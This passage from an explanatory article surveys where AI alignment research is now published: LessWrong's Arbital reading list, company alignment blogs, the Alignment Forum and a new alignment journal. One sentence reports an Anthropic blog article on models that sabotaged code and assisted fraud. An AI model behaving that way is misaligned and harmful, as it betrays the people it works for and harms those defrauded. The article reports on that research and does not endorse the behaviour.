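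New readers have the LessWrong team's reading list, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, in place of the missing paths. It is ordered so that someone can start at the top without missing any major background. The team first chose about twenty pages, and the list grew to 38 entries in two tiers. The second tier contains harder or more specialised pages, including those on Goodhart's curse and fully updated deference. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed the selection. One person who recommended the list to LessWrong's readers said that reading the original pages had made even familiar ideas, such as the orthogonality thesis, clearer.

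The articles are now easier to find and read than to dispute. When a reader clicked the comment button to dispute one, a box for proposing changes to the page covered the article. The LessWrong team agreed to reconsider the box's wording but still wanted comments to be less prominent on reference pages, because they go out of date.

### Where researchers publish now

AI companies now publish much of their alignment research on their own sites. OpenAI opened a blog for it on 1 December 2025. OpenAI's *Hello World* compares the blog to a lab notebook, for ideas too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper. Fallenstein had wanted IAFF partly for such unfinished work. Bashkansky (2025) told LessWrong's readers in *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* that this work had lacked a suitable venue because it was often too short or informal for the company's main blog, and "most OpenAI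 researchers aren't on LessWrong".

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* publishes experiments on current models, including a July 2026 article on models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also posts alignment research on its own site. Google DeepMind's researchers have a blog but put most of their informal work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One of them argued that a separate site mostly benefits the company's reputation, not readers.

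People still go to LessWrong to argue about what the companies publish. In a comment on Bashkansky's announcement, Habryka objected that OpenAI had described its aim as developing AI capable of improving itself, without asking whether anyone could do so safely. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company should not develop such AI if it could not be done safely. OpenAI amended its post, and the sentence Habryka quoted now includes the word "safely", with a footnote.

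The Alignment Forum is also still a standard source for surveys of the field. *Methodology* explains how a team reviewing technical safety research in 2025 collected every post on the forum and every LessWrong post about AI, but also searched preprints, company blogs, conference pages and Twitter. The final list had about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before, partly because the team had searched more thoroughly.

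The forum is therefore no longer central to alignment research as a whole, and someone who read only the forum would miss many of the most important experiments. It probably matters most for the kind of theory IAFF published, which has few other outlets. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences were on agent foundations.

A new journal may become another venue for this work. Its founders argued in *An Alignment Journal* (2026) that forums and preprint sites are quick but do not certify quality or give research much institutional standing. Habryka had earlier reported in *Review AI Alignment posts* that many people in the field wanted a better review process. The journal's founders plan to pay reviewers and have them write a short assessment to accompany each paper.

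*The Alignment Journal* names Vanessa Kosoy among its senior editors and Paul Christiano among its advisers. The editors welcome work on agent foundations, counterexamples, and failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain why they failed. Eisenstat's refutations of the proof-length conjecture would have suited the journal. The editors began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

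The founders wanted to reach academics as well as LessWrong's readers, but a commenter thought the first announcement assumed too much of LessWrong's worldview for an ordinary academic to feel it was written for them. One founder replied that they had not aimed it at LessWrong and that "it's just how we tend to talk".
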